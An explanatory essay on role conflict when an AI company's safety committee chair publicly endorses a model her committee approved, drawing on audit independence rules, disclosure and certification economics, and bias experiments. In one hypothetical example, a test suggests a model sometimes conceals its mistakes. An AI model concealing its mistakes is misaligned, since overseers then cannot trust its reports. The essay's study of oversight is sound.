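# When an Oversight Body Also Speaks for the Company It Oversees

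## Oversight bodies, spokespersons and the difference between a finding and an endorsement

An oversight body is a committee, board, trust or officer that reviews what an organisation does and has the power to object to it or stop it. Companies, hospitals, universities and governments all have them. Overseers do most of their work in private, but they sometimes speak publicly about the organisation they review, including in support of it. An overseer who speaks in support of the organisation is both its reviewer and its representative, and the duties of those roles can conflict. This is usually called role conflict.

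Suppose an AI company has a safety committee that reviews the safety of its models and can delay their release. The committee's five members spend ten days reading the company's test results on a new model and questioning its engineers, then vote four to one to approve the release. The company's announcement the next day includes a short film in which the committee's chair says, "This model is safe, and I am proud of the team that built it." The chair takes no fee for her committee work and owns no shares in the company. She believes what she said, and she may be right.

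Nobody in this story lied or took a bribe, but the public has heard the chair speak only in support of the launch. Viewers of the film do not learn that one member voted no, or which tests the committee never saw.

### What an overseer owes and what a spokesperson owes

Financial auditing offers the most developed account of an overseer's duties, because courts and regulators have argued about them for decades. An outside auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. In *United States v. Arthur Young Company* (1984), an accounting firm wanted to keep its working papers from the tax authorities, as lawyers can, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused. The Court reasoned that a lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and advocate, with a duty to present the client's case in the most favourable light, whereas an auditor "assumes a public responsibility transcending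 any employment relationship with the client". POGO's *Accounting's Big Lie*, an American watchdog group's attack on the profession, quotes this passage against today's auditors.

An auditor therefore has two practical duties. The first is to find out independently, as far as possible, whether the figures are right, instead of relying on management's word. The US Supreme Court treated this as an ethical and a professional obligation. The second duty is to be willing to reach damaging conclusions. In its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, which took effect in 2001, the US Securities and Exchange Commission wanted auditors to be able to decide against the interests of the client's management and even of their own firm.

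An auditor owes all this to investors and creditors. It is less clear whom a safety committee serves. Its members may be company directors, who owe the company loyalty, and it may report to the board, while the people with most at stake in its decisions are users and members of the public. A body inside the organisation can still do real oversight. Under American government auditing standards, the independence requirement applies even to internal audit teams that report only to senior management, and placing such a team within the reporting line of the areas it audits counts as a threat to independence. A safety committee inside the company therefore needs some distance from the people who build and launch the models.

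A spokesperson's first duty is to the client. PRSA's *Ethics for an Evolving Profession*, which contains the ethics code of the Public Relations Society of America, lists advocacy, loyalty and honesty among the profession's values and instructs members to act in the best interests of the client or employer. Even independence there means being candid with the client, since members give "objective counsel to those we represent". The code still does not permit deceit, and one of its examples of misconduct is a member who publicly declares a client's product safe without disclosing evidence to the contrary. If the committee in the launch case had seen troubling results, the chair's line in the film would have been poor conduct even by the standards of public relations.

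An honest spokesperson and an honest overseer would still handle an ambiguous result differently. Suppose one test out of forty suggests that the model sometimes conceals its mistakes, and the engineers think the test is faulty. A spokesperson who agrees with the engineers can reasonably focus the announcement on the other thirty-nine. An overseer has to examine the fortieth, ask for a rerun, and report the doubt if it remains.

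Several kinds of body carry an overseer's duties in some form:

- Audit committees are groups of company directors who supervise financial reporting and deal with the outside auditor.
- Institutional review boards examine research on human subjects before it starts and can refuse to allow it.
- Trial monitoring boards watch the results of a clinical trial as they come in and can recommend stopping it.
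- Ombudsmen take complaints about an organisation and look into them or help to resolve them.
- Safety committees, inside AI companies or attached to them, review models and their release.
- Outside evaluators are separate organisations that test an AI company's models or examine its safety claims.

### Five things an overseer can do in public

After Tuesday's vote, the chair could stay silent, describe the committee's procedure, publish a finding, endorse the model, or defend the company once critics appeared. Her choice was therefore broader than whether to appear in the film, and a listener can draw a different conclusion from each option.

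A committee may decline to comment by saying, "The committee does not comment on individual releases." Listeners learn nothing about the model from this, provided the committee gives the same answer every time. If it comments on some launches but not others, people will begin to read meaning into its silence.

A committee might describe its procedure by saying, "We met four times over ten days, read the company's tests for biological and cyber misuse, and voted before the company set a release date." A listener can judge from this how serious the review was, but can infer what the committee thought of the model only from the fact that it was released. Outside evaluators have started to publish such descriptions before they have any results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) sets out the terms on which staff of the nonprofit research lab will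 spend six weeks inside OpenAI. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, decides requests for more access, and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. Readers who know these terms can judge roughly how much to discount the eventual report. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), another evaluator, Apollo Research, describes OpenAI's consent to this sort of openness as an essential part of its own arrangement with the company.

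In a finding, the overseer goes further and states what it reviewed, against what standard, on what evidence and with what result. It issues the finding whether or not the result pleases the company. In the launch case, the committee might say, "On the company's own tests, the model stayed below the company's threshold for biological misuse. We did not examine its behaviour on long unsupervised tasks, and one member voted against approval." The listener then knows something definite about the model and the limits of that knowledge. Someone who thinks the threshold is too high can say so without calling the committee dishonest.

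A finding is valuable largely because the overseer could have announced a different result. If management withholds relevant information, an auditor must replace a clean opinion with a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion, or a disclaimer, which is a refusal to give any opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court expected that prospect to keep companies forthcoming with their auditors. A committee that publishes only its approvals loses most of this effect.

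The chair's sentence, "This model is safe", is an endorsement because it invites people to trust the company or its product. It leaves out the standard the committee applied, the evidence and the dissent, so a listener has little to rely on except the chair's standing. It also claims more than the committee decided, even if approval seems to imply that the model is safe. The committee voted on whether the model met the company's conditions for release, but to someone watching a launch film, "safe" covers uses and dangers that no member looked at.

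US federal ethics rules bar officials from using their title or authority to endorse a product, service or enterprise, with a few exceptions. One exception in the 2026 text, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, covers endorsements that result from documenting compliance with an agency's requirements or standards. An official may therefore state in the agency's name that a product meets a standard, but may not use that name to praise the product generally. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction for AI. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in 2026, tests volunteered models on data their developers have not seen and publishes the scores, with a notice that NIST does not endorse any participant's system. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data.

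Companies can turn a finding into an endorsement by quoting it. NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather, anticipates this in a rule for distributors it certifies. Under the eCFR's *Limitation on endorsements*, certification is not an endorsement, and the distributor may not imply that it is. The setting can have the same effect as a careless quotation. If the chair had read the committee's finding word for word in the launch film, between the product demonstration and the price, many viewers would have taken it as a recommendation.

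An oversight body may also defend the company later, when someone criticizes it. Suppose that a week after the launch, outside researchers report that the model gives dangerous advice, and the committee's chair tells a newspaper, "The critics have misread the evidence, and the company did everything it should have." This shows listeners that she has taken a side, and an employee who was about to bring the committee a complaint on the same subject would have reason to expect an unsympathetic hearing. The chair can still correct mistakes about the committee's own work without taking a side. If the newspaper wrote that the committee never saw the cyber tests, she could reply, "We saw them before we voted," which describes the committee's procedure even though it happens to help the company.

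### Independence, and conflicts that involve no money

The chair may well have voted on Tuesday with an open mind. If she did, she had independence in fact, which auditors also call independence of mind. GAO's *Independence*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, defines it as a state of mind in which a reviewer works unaffected by anything that compromises professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the reviewer's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered.

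The SEC reasoned that the appearance of objectivity matters because outsiders can rarely observe objectivity directly, so their confidence in an audit rests largely on what they can see of the auditor's position. It cited the Supreme Court's warning that if investors came to view the auditor as the client's advocate, the value of the audit "might well be lost". On this view, an audit is meant both to be objective and to let investors rely on its objectivity, and an auditor can achieve the first without the second.

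The test could be unfair, since anyone can claim to find anything suspicious. The SEC addressed this by tying it to a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant facts and circumstances, which excludes idle suspicion. In the launch case, the result depends partly on when the chair recorded her part. A film that appears the morning after a vote probably took longer than a night to make. If she recorded her part the week before, the company was already counting on a yes, and an informed outsider could fairly doubt that she was free to vote no. If the company first called her after the vote, Tuesday's decision looks sound, but the next one looks weaker because by then outsiders know her as someone who appears at launches.

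She has no financial conflict of interest, in which a reviewer stands to gain or lose money by the outcome. Money gets most of the attention in arguments about oversight. POGO, for instance, complains that auditors have every reason to keep the companies they audit happy, because those companies are also their clients. But role conflict can exist without a financial stake. GAO lists seven threats to independence, and the self-interest threat is the one that covers an auditor's financial stake. Separate entries cover bias, which can arise from loyalty to a group or organisation; familiarity, which can arise from a long association; and taking part in management. An unpaid volunteer could present all three. The SEC's general standard, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) prints it, also lists a conflicting interest and being an advocate for the client as separate grounds for concern. Accountants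 call the latter the advocacy threat.

The rules for American officials make the same separation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) bans using public office to endorse a product separately from using it for private gain, and it makes no exemption for good causes. In one example in the eCFR, an Assistant Attorney General raising money for a homeless shelter may not sign the letter with that title. The official gains nothing and the shelter may deserve the money, but the title belongs to the office, and people who receive the letter may respond to the office.

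The remedies differ too. A reviewer with shares can sell them, and one with a consulting fee can give it up. The chair has no financial interest to give up, so she can either stop speaking for the company or recuse herself from later decisions about the model she praised. Recusal would leave the committee without its chair when it makes decisions about the model she knows best.

### Why companies ask and overseers agree

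Companies ask overseers to speak for them because an overseer's word is more credible than their own. Everyone expects a company to call its product safe. When someone who could have blocked the release says the same thing, it sounds like the result of a test that the product might have failed, and the company in effect borrows the credibility of the review. AI developers openly want outside confirmation. According to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, assessments by outsiders may in some contexts "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". That aim is legitimate when the confidence comes from the assessment. PRSA describes the illegitimate version in its position paper on "pay for play", the practice of paying media outlets for coverage without disclosing it. The audience believes that the outlet chose the material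 on merit, and so gives it a third party's credibility that it never earned. An audience can make the same mistake about a committee chair even if nobody paid for the chair's statement.

Overseers have their own reasons to agree, most of them decent. Some want to educate the public, and a launch is when the public is listening. A chair who has spent ten days with a team of engineers may feel loyal to them and proud that her questions improved the model. She may also be tired of reading that her committee is a rubber stamp. The wish to correct errors is probably the hardest of these motives to resist, since a false account of the review misleads the people the review is meant to serve. She can correct it by saying what the committee did and what it found, but an interviewer will usually then ask whether the model is safe.

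## What an overseer's endorsement tells an outsider

Suppose the interviewer does ask, and the chair answers that the model is safe. Even if a listener has no doubt of her honesty, how much more confident her answer should make him depends on what she would have said about a worse model. If she would have praised almost anything the company built, her praise for this model is weak evidence.

### Two committees, one endorsement

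Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are a listener's odds, before hearing the endorsement, that the release meets the safety standard. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an endorsement if the release meets the standard, divided by the probability of an endorsement if it does not. If the ratio is 1, the endorsement does not change the listener's odds.

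In an example with invented numbers, a listener starts out 90% confident that a release is adequate, which is odds of 9 to 1. Committee A only reviews releases. It endorses 95% of adequate ones and, because reviewers make mistakes, 10% of inadequate ones. Its likelihood ratio is 9.5, so its endorsement raises the odds to 85.5 to 1 and cuts the chance that the release is inadequate from 10% to about 1%. Committee B also speaks for the company, and it endorses 99% of adequate releases and 80% of inadequate ones. Its likelihood ratio is only 1.24, so its endorsement cuts that chance from 10% to about 8%.

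Outsiders rarely know which kind of committee they are hearing from. If a listener thinks A and B are equally likely, the chance of an endorsement is the average of the two committees' rates, which is 97% for an adequate release and 45% for an inadequate one. An adequate release is then 2.16 times as likely to be endorsed as an inadequate one.

If one endorsed release turns out to be inadequate, the odds that the listener is dealing with committee B go from even to 8 to 1, or 89%, because B endorses inadequate releases eight times as often as committee A (80% against 10%). The next endorsement then has a ratio of 1.36, even if the listener still starts by giving the next release a 90% chance of being adequate.

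| What the listener believes about the committee | Endorses if adequate | Endorses if inadequate | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly A | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 98.8% |
| Certainly B | 99% | 80% | 1.24 | 91.8% |
| A or B, equally likely | 97% | 45% | 2.16 | 95.1% |
| 89% likely to be B, after one failure | 98.6% | 72.2% | 1.36 | 92.5% |

An honest committee can suffer this loss through bad luck alone. In the example, one release in ten is inadequate and A endorses one in ten of those, so over twenty releases A has about an 18% chance of endorsing at least one inadequate release. The listener sees only the failure, which B would also have produced, and may conclude that A is like B. American aviation officials invited the same inference in 1996 when they vouched for the airline ValuJet weeks before it stopped flying.

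Public refusals repair the damage. A refuses 13.5% of all releases and B refuses 2.9%, so one refusal lowers the listener's belief that the committee is B from 89% to 63%, and a second lowers it to 27%. More endorsements will not repair it, even if every one proves right, because B endorses adequate releases slightly more often than A does, so each success very slightly raises the probability that the committee is B.

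The example also makes independence in appearance more precise. If outsiders at first see only a 10% chance that the committee is B, its endorsements have a ratio of 5.6. If the chair's part in the launch film then raises that chance to 50%, the ratio falls to 2.16, even though nobody on the committee has changed how they vote. In these terms, when the SEC worries about what investors can see of an auditor's position, it is worrying about the listener's starting belief.

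### When a committee speaks only if it is pleased

Many committees would rather not refuse in public, and could instead praise the releases they like and say nothing about the rest. A listener who knows that a review took place can treat the missing endorsement as a refusal. With the same invented numbers, silence from A lowers the listener's confidence from 90% to 33%, and silence from B lowers it to 31%, even though B's praise is very weak evidence.

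If a committee has praised three launches, outsiders will read its silence about the fourth as a warning, even if it didn't intend one. The members may still be arguing with the engineers about one test, or the chair may be on holiday. Management can predict how the silence will look, so it has every reason to press the committee for praise.

Two economists set out the general argument in 1981. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes that each hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may be vague or say nothing. If the seller says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". A buyer should likewise take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven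 would have said seven. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the statement, the seller does best by telling them everything. Economists call this unravelling, and it holds even for a monopolist selling to customers who will never buy again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may withhold any of them but may not misreport them. The buyer responds to the salesman with "extreme skepticism", which leads him to disclose everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. If a launch film quotes three tests out of forty, a viewer could likewise assume that the other thirty-seven results are no better than the weakest of the three.

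The argument depends on strong assumptions, namely that statements are true, easy to make and easy to check afterwards, and that buyers know the seller has the information. Grossman contrasted a claim about the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can check by counting, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. "This model is safe" resembles the doctor's claim, while a finding that the model stayed below a stated threshold on a named test is closer to the claim about oranges. Milgrom acknowledged that his own result requires even more, because the buyer must also be able to verify the salesman's statement that he has reported everything.

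Unravelling stops when outsiders do not know whether there was anything to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information when releasing it would not hurt the firm's future earnings. Later economists took from it the idea that a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple case in which a seller's test of a product is sometimes inconclusive, so a seller who knows the product is poor stays silent and looks the same as one whose test was inconclusive.

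The effect could be large for safety committees. Suppose committee A reviews only half of the company's releases, chosen without regard to quality, and outsiders never learn which half. Its silence then lowers a listener's confidence only from 90% to 83%, whereas silence after a known review lowered it to 33%. Announcing that a review has begun would restore most of the lost information, and so would requiring the committee to issue a statement in a fixed form after every review.

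A duty of confidentiality also makes silence hard to interpret. If the duty covers every release, the committee is equally likely to be silent whether or not it approves (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the outsider learns nothing from it. A partial duty is worse for the outsider, because the committee can cite it to avoid commenting on releases it dislikes and still find ways to praise those it likes. The outsider then can't tell whether the committee is silent by obligation or by choice.

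Real audiences are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics literature, describes the same pattern in American supermarkets. Many makers of fattier salad dressings did not publish the fat content until a labelling law forced them to. Sales of the fattiest dressings then fell significantly, so buyers had evidently not assumed the worst.

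If the committee speaks selectively, journalists, researchers and other outsiders who follow it closely will treat its silence as a warning, which it may not have intended. Much of the public will not notice the silence and will remember only the praise.

### Certifiers who depend on the companies they certify

Economists have studied certifiers who inspect products for a fee, a role similar to the endorsing committee's. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that a certifier can withhold nearly everything it learns without lying. In the markets he modelled, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

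For example, suppose three sellers have products worth 0, 50 and 100 to buyers, and buyers treat any product without a certificate as worthless. If the certifier reveals exact quality for a flat fee of 50, only the two better sellers will pay, so it earns 100. At a fee of 100, only the best seller will pay, and the certifier still earns 100. If it instead gives every paying seller the same certificate, whatever the product's quality, buyers will pay the average value of 50 for any certified product. The certifier can then charge all three sellers 50 each and earn 150. The sellers need the certificate to sell anything, but its likelihood ratio is 1 because good and bad products both carry it.

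Changing the fee is not a simple cure for this. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, American reformers blamed credit rating agencies' fees, which rose with the rating and so encouraged inflated ratings, and proposed flat fees paid in advance. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, found that a profit-seeking certifier limited to flat fees will issue vaguer certificates. In the example, the certifier could also earn 150 with exact certificates by charging 0, 50 and 100 for the three grades. A flat fee removes the incentive to inflate ratings but creates an incentive to be vague, at least where the certifier can choose how much it reveals.

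Vague certificates are also common in practice. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note in *Coarse Grades* that product-safety certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory give a pass or a fail and typically keep the exact results confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label likewise shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label shows its actual energy use.

Coarse reporting is sometimes useful, however. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (2024), Asseyer and Weksler found that a regulator who wanted buyers to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise test than a profit-seeking certifier does, because more sellers would then seek certification and buyers could infer more from a seller's lack of it. A safety committee might likewise inform the public better with a short, plain result on every release than with a detailed report on a few. In *Strategic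 Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001), Albano and Lizzeri found more benefit from certifiers than in the earlier model. When sellers can choose the quality of their products, a certifier improves buyers' information and so gives sellers a reason to raise quality, though not to the level they would choose if buyers were fully informed.

Most safety committees do not charge for each certificate, and the chair in the launch case takes no fee at all. The models therefore apply only to the extent that a reviewer wants something else from the company, such as continued access, reappointment or goodwill. They also suggest asking, of any endorsement, how many products fail to get one. Edelman, whose work Dranove and Jin cite, found that websites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it, and blamed the issuer for checking too little.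 For a visitor who knew this, the seal had a likelihood ratio below 1 and was a reason for caution.

In some models, such as Lizzeri's, competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn. It can also let a company shop around for a favourable verdict. Suppose a company privately consults three evaluators, each as careful as committee A and each making independent mistakes, and publishes only the most favourable verdict. An inadequate release then has a 27% chance of being passed by at least one of them. The likelihood ratio of a published pass falls from 9.5 to 3.7. Each evaluator has done honest work, but an outsider who sees only the published verdict cannot tell that the company consulted two others.

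### Claims that cost nothing

Unlike someone issuing a certificate, the chair can say her sentence in the film without running a test or risking a penalty. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what a listener can learn from them when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants a slightly different outcome.

In a simple case of their model, again with invented numbers, the chair knows a model's safety score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and wants listeners to believe it is 10 points higher than it is. If they took her exact figures at face value, she would add 10 points. They would learn to subtract 10, she would then add 20, and so on, so listeners could not rely on any exact figure she gave.

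Listeners can still believe her if she reports only broad categories. Suppose she can say only "below 30" or "above 30", which lead listeners to estimate 15 or 65. If the true score is 30, she wants them to believe 40, which is equally far from both estimates, so she has no preference. With a lower score she prefers the lower estimate, and with a higher score the higher one, so she has no reason to lie. With a lean of 10 points, she can credibly report at most two categories. If her lean reaches 25 points, no categories are credible and listeners should ignore her.

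Crawford and Sobel find that, in general, the speaker reports only which broad range the truth falls in, and that listeners can expect to do better as the two sides' interests get closer. An overseer's private sympathy for the company therefore matters even if she never says anything false. A slight lean makes her statements imprecise, and a strong one makes her praise uninformative, because listeners know she would have offered it anyway.

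### When an endorsement can be informative

The case for letting overseers endorse the company is that they usually risk something by doing so. A scientist who chairs a safety committee may have spent thirty years earning her colleagues' respect, and could lose much of it by vouching for a dangerous model. An expert who signs a statement that investors rely on may face a lawsuit. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies cases between claims that a speaker cannot falsify and claims that a speaker can falsify without consequence. In these cases, the speaker can lie but faces some penalty for it.

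Grossman's account of warranties explains how accepting a penalty for failure can signal quality that is hard to prove. A lawyer cannot easily convince a client of his skill by describing his past cases, but he can offer to take $10,000 if he wins and $1,000 if he loses. An unskilled lawyer would find those terms unattractive. An overseer who would lose something if a product she endorsed failed is in effect offering a warranty backed by her reputation.

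How much an overseer's endorsement tells an outsider depends on the penalty for endorsing an inadequate release and the chance of incurring it. Suppose an endorsement earns the chair of an oversight body 10 units of goodwill from the company, and she would lose 200 if the release publicly failed. If half of all inadequate releases come to light, it is in her interest to endorse only when she puts the chance of inadequacy below 10%. If only one in twenty comes to light, her expected loss never exceeds her gain, so she can endorse everything. If the penalty is very large, a frightened chair will withhold her endorsement from many sound models, and outsiders will learn less from its absence.

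The research that Dranove and Jin review suggests that concern for reputation only partly keeps certifiers honest. Outsiders may need a long time to tell honest error from manipulation, and a certifier can build a good reputation with accurate reports and exploit it later. In one model of rating agencies, reputation is enough to keep them honest only if a large part of their income comes from rating simple assets. In another, agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when more of their audience takes ratings at face value. The effect of reputation also depends on whom the certifier wants to impress. An American garage that tests car emissions, for example, may pass a failing car because a reputation for easy passes brings in customers.

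An endorsement can therefore be good evidence, under fairly demanding conditions. The endorser must have examined the product well enough to tell whether it is adequate. Failures must become public reasonably soon, and people must be able to link them to her endorsement. She must stand to lose more from such a failure than she gains by pleasing the company, and outsiders need to know how often she has refused to endorse a product.

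The chair in the launch film may meet the first condition, since she spent ten days on the review, but she does badly on the others. Her committee does not publish its refusals, some harms from a model might take years to surface, and "safe" is vague enough that she could defend it after almost any failure. To put her reputation at real risk, she would have to name the standard the model met and the result that would prove her wrong, which would make her statement a finding.

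## How speaking for a company affects the overseer's judgement and sources

Committees A and B differ from the start in how readily they endorse inadequate releases, but a real committee can drift from one towards the other. If its chair regularly speaks for the company, she may come to weigh evidence in the company's favour, and employees may stop bringing her evidence that would change her mind. Many experiments in psychology and economics bear on her judgement, but the evidence about employees is more indirect.

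### People who argue a side come to believe it

It is hard to tell whether speaking for a company changes people's minds, because they usually speak for companies they already admire. Competitive debating avoids this problem because the organisers assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments. The debaters learned their motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions just before the debate. The researchers offered cash prizes for accurate answers, so debaters who slanted an answer towards their own side reduced their chance of winning.

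When a factual statement helped their side, debaters rated it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. Debaters arguing for a motion also rated its supporters' chances of winning in parallel debates about 6 points higher than those arguing against it did, even though their own skill made no difference in those debates. Both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation. On a third measure, how debaters divided money between charities, the researchers found no reliable difference between the sides until after the debate.

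After an hour of listening to the other side, debaters could list more opposing arguments, but the gaps had not closed. At the two tournaments with a next-day check, most of the gap in factual beliefs was still there. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. Among more experienced debaters, the gap on facts was about half as large, but the gap in confidence was the same size.

These effects are only about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies, a difference that Schwardmann and colleagues attribute partly to publication bias and to the choice of polarizing topics in the laboratory. For someone who speaks publicly as part of her work, the smaller figure is probably the better guide. It also measures the gap between two opposing sides, so a neutral person who took one side might move by only 3 or 4 points. If the chair of a safety committee needs to be 90% confident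 to approve a release, a shift of that size could change her vote when the evidence leaves her at 87%, but not when it leaves her at 70%.

The debaters' beliefs had shifted during preparation, before they spoke. A company that sends the chair a draft script a week before the vote may therefore influence the vote, even if she records nothing until afterwards. Warning her about the bias may not help much. The tournaments' adjudicators, who came from the same debating community, predicted the gap in confidence almost exactly, yet the debaters still showed it. The adjudicators, who argued for neither side, also answered the factual questions somewhat more accurately than the debaters.

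### Auditors and hired agents

Auditors resemble a safety committee more than debaters do, because their job is to be impartial. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five short cases to which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those assigned to the investor approved it 21% of the time.

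The difference is modest, a little over a third of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but not significantly. But the role was only a line in the instructions, and the auditors had reasons to be careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

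A bias of this size would make a safety committee's endorsement less informative to the people relying on it. If committee A's rate of endorsing inadequate releases rose by the same 8 points, from 10% to 18%, while its rate for adequate ones stayed at 95%, the likelihood ratio of its endorsement would fall from 9.5 to 5.3. That is still far higher than committee B's ratio of 1.24.

In their other two experiments, Moore and colleagues asked people to take a side openly and then to be impartial in private. In one, 112 people worked in groups of four made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale, and the agents advised their clients on its value. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private valuation, and could earn a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents privately valued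 the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

Agents on a flat fee gained nothing from a high or low price, yet their valuations also favoured their clients, and the form of payment made no significant difference to the bias. This matters for an unpaid chair, whom people might otherwise assume to be independent. The agents also underestimated their bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million on average, when those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the underlying process "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

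It is unclear whether a chair who kept away from the engineers would judge their model more impartially. The last experiment, with another 112 people, compared agents who never met their clients with agents who sat beside them or spent a few minutes getting to know them. Agents who never met their clients leaned towards them by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but with only 56 agents in all, the difference could have been chance.

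These agents knew their side before they read anything, so some of the bias may have come from one-sided reading. An older mock-trial experiment by Babcock and colleagues (1995), reviewed by Schwardmann and colleagues, isolates this effect. Opposing negotiators disagreed more about a fair settlement if they learned their side before reading the case than if they learned it afterwards. A later replication found an effect about half as large but still considerable. A chair is therefore in a better position if she finishes reading the test results before anyone mentions a launch film than if she reads them knowing that she will appear in it.

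### When bad news follows an approval

Nobody assigned a side to the chair in the launch case. She read the evidence, voted to approve the model, and then said publicly what she already believed, so appearing in the film could do little to change her opinion of the model that week. The appearance may affect her judgement more later, when outside researchers report that the model gives dangerous advice and the committee has to decide whether to restrict it.

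Psychologists call the tendency to put more into a failing course of action escalation of commitment. Research on it began with the experiment in Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), in which participants played a company executive. Some chose which of two parts of the company would get extra money, while others read that someone else had chosen. All of them then learned how both parts had done over the next five years and divided a further $20 million between the two parts. Participants put far more into a failing choice if it had been their own. The experiment did not test whether making the choice in public had an effect.

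The finding has replicated poorly. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the Economics and Business Review (2021), repeated the experiment with 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had, and found no effect of personal responsibility. Participants gave more money to whichever part was doing better. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, had also found no escalation. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists a 2022 attempt with mixed results, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

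Staw asked the participants who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues dropped this step from their 2021 replication because writing a justification might also improve people's memory of the facts, which would confound the result. But the written justification is the part of Staw's design that most resembles a public endorsement, so the failed replication is weaker evidence about the chair than about executives who make a choice without speaking publicly about it.

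Preferring the original choice may matter more than being responsible for it. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people who had made the original choice tended to favour it more strongly, and that this preference accounted for the whole effect of responsibility. People who preferred the choice but had not made it reinvested about as much as those who had. If that is right, recusing the chair from the later decision helps only if her replacement is less attached to the model. A deputy who also admired it might be no improvement, but the member who voted no probably would be. In a working organisation, Dunegan found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first.

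The chair's four colleagues may not correct her. In *Comparison of allocations by individuals and interacting groups*, which used a version of Staw's task, groups of three put more money into a failing course of action than individuals did, though only after several rounds of decisions. This is a single study of a task that has replicated badly, but it does not support the idea that having several members is enough to protect a committee from this error.

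### When having to justify a decision helps

An obvious remedy for biased judgement is to make people explain their judgements, which researchers call accountability. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments on it. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when it reduces people's biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Two conditions especially relevant to an overseer are whether she knows what her audience thinks and whether she has already committed herself to a position.

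If the chair has not made up her mind and knows that the chief executive wants a launch, the easiest course is to move towards his view. If she expects to explain herself to people whose opinions she does not know, she has to anticipate objections from several directions, and she becomes more critical of her own thinking. Once she has committed herself, she will spend most of her effort defending her position. Experimenters have found support for all three patterns. A researcher told Government Executive (2017) that people who must answer for something they cannot undo concentrate on reasons why they are right and their critics are wrong, which makes them "more extreme and more rigid".

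On Monday, before Tuesday's vote, having to write an explanation for readers with varied and unknown views should therefore make the chair more careful. On Wednesday, after the film, the same demand for reasons can harm her judgement, because having to explain why the model is safe gives her a position to defend. When the newspaper calls about the dangerous advice, she is likely to start by looking for flaws in the researchers' report.

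An endorsement leaves her with more to defend than a finding would. The new report contradicts her claim that the model was safe. If she had instead issued a finding that listed what the committee had not examined, she could accept bad news about those areas without having been wrong. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of statement, but the difference follows fairly directly from the role commitment plays in them.

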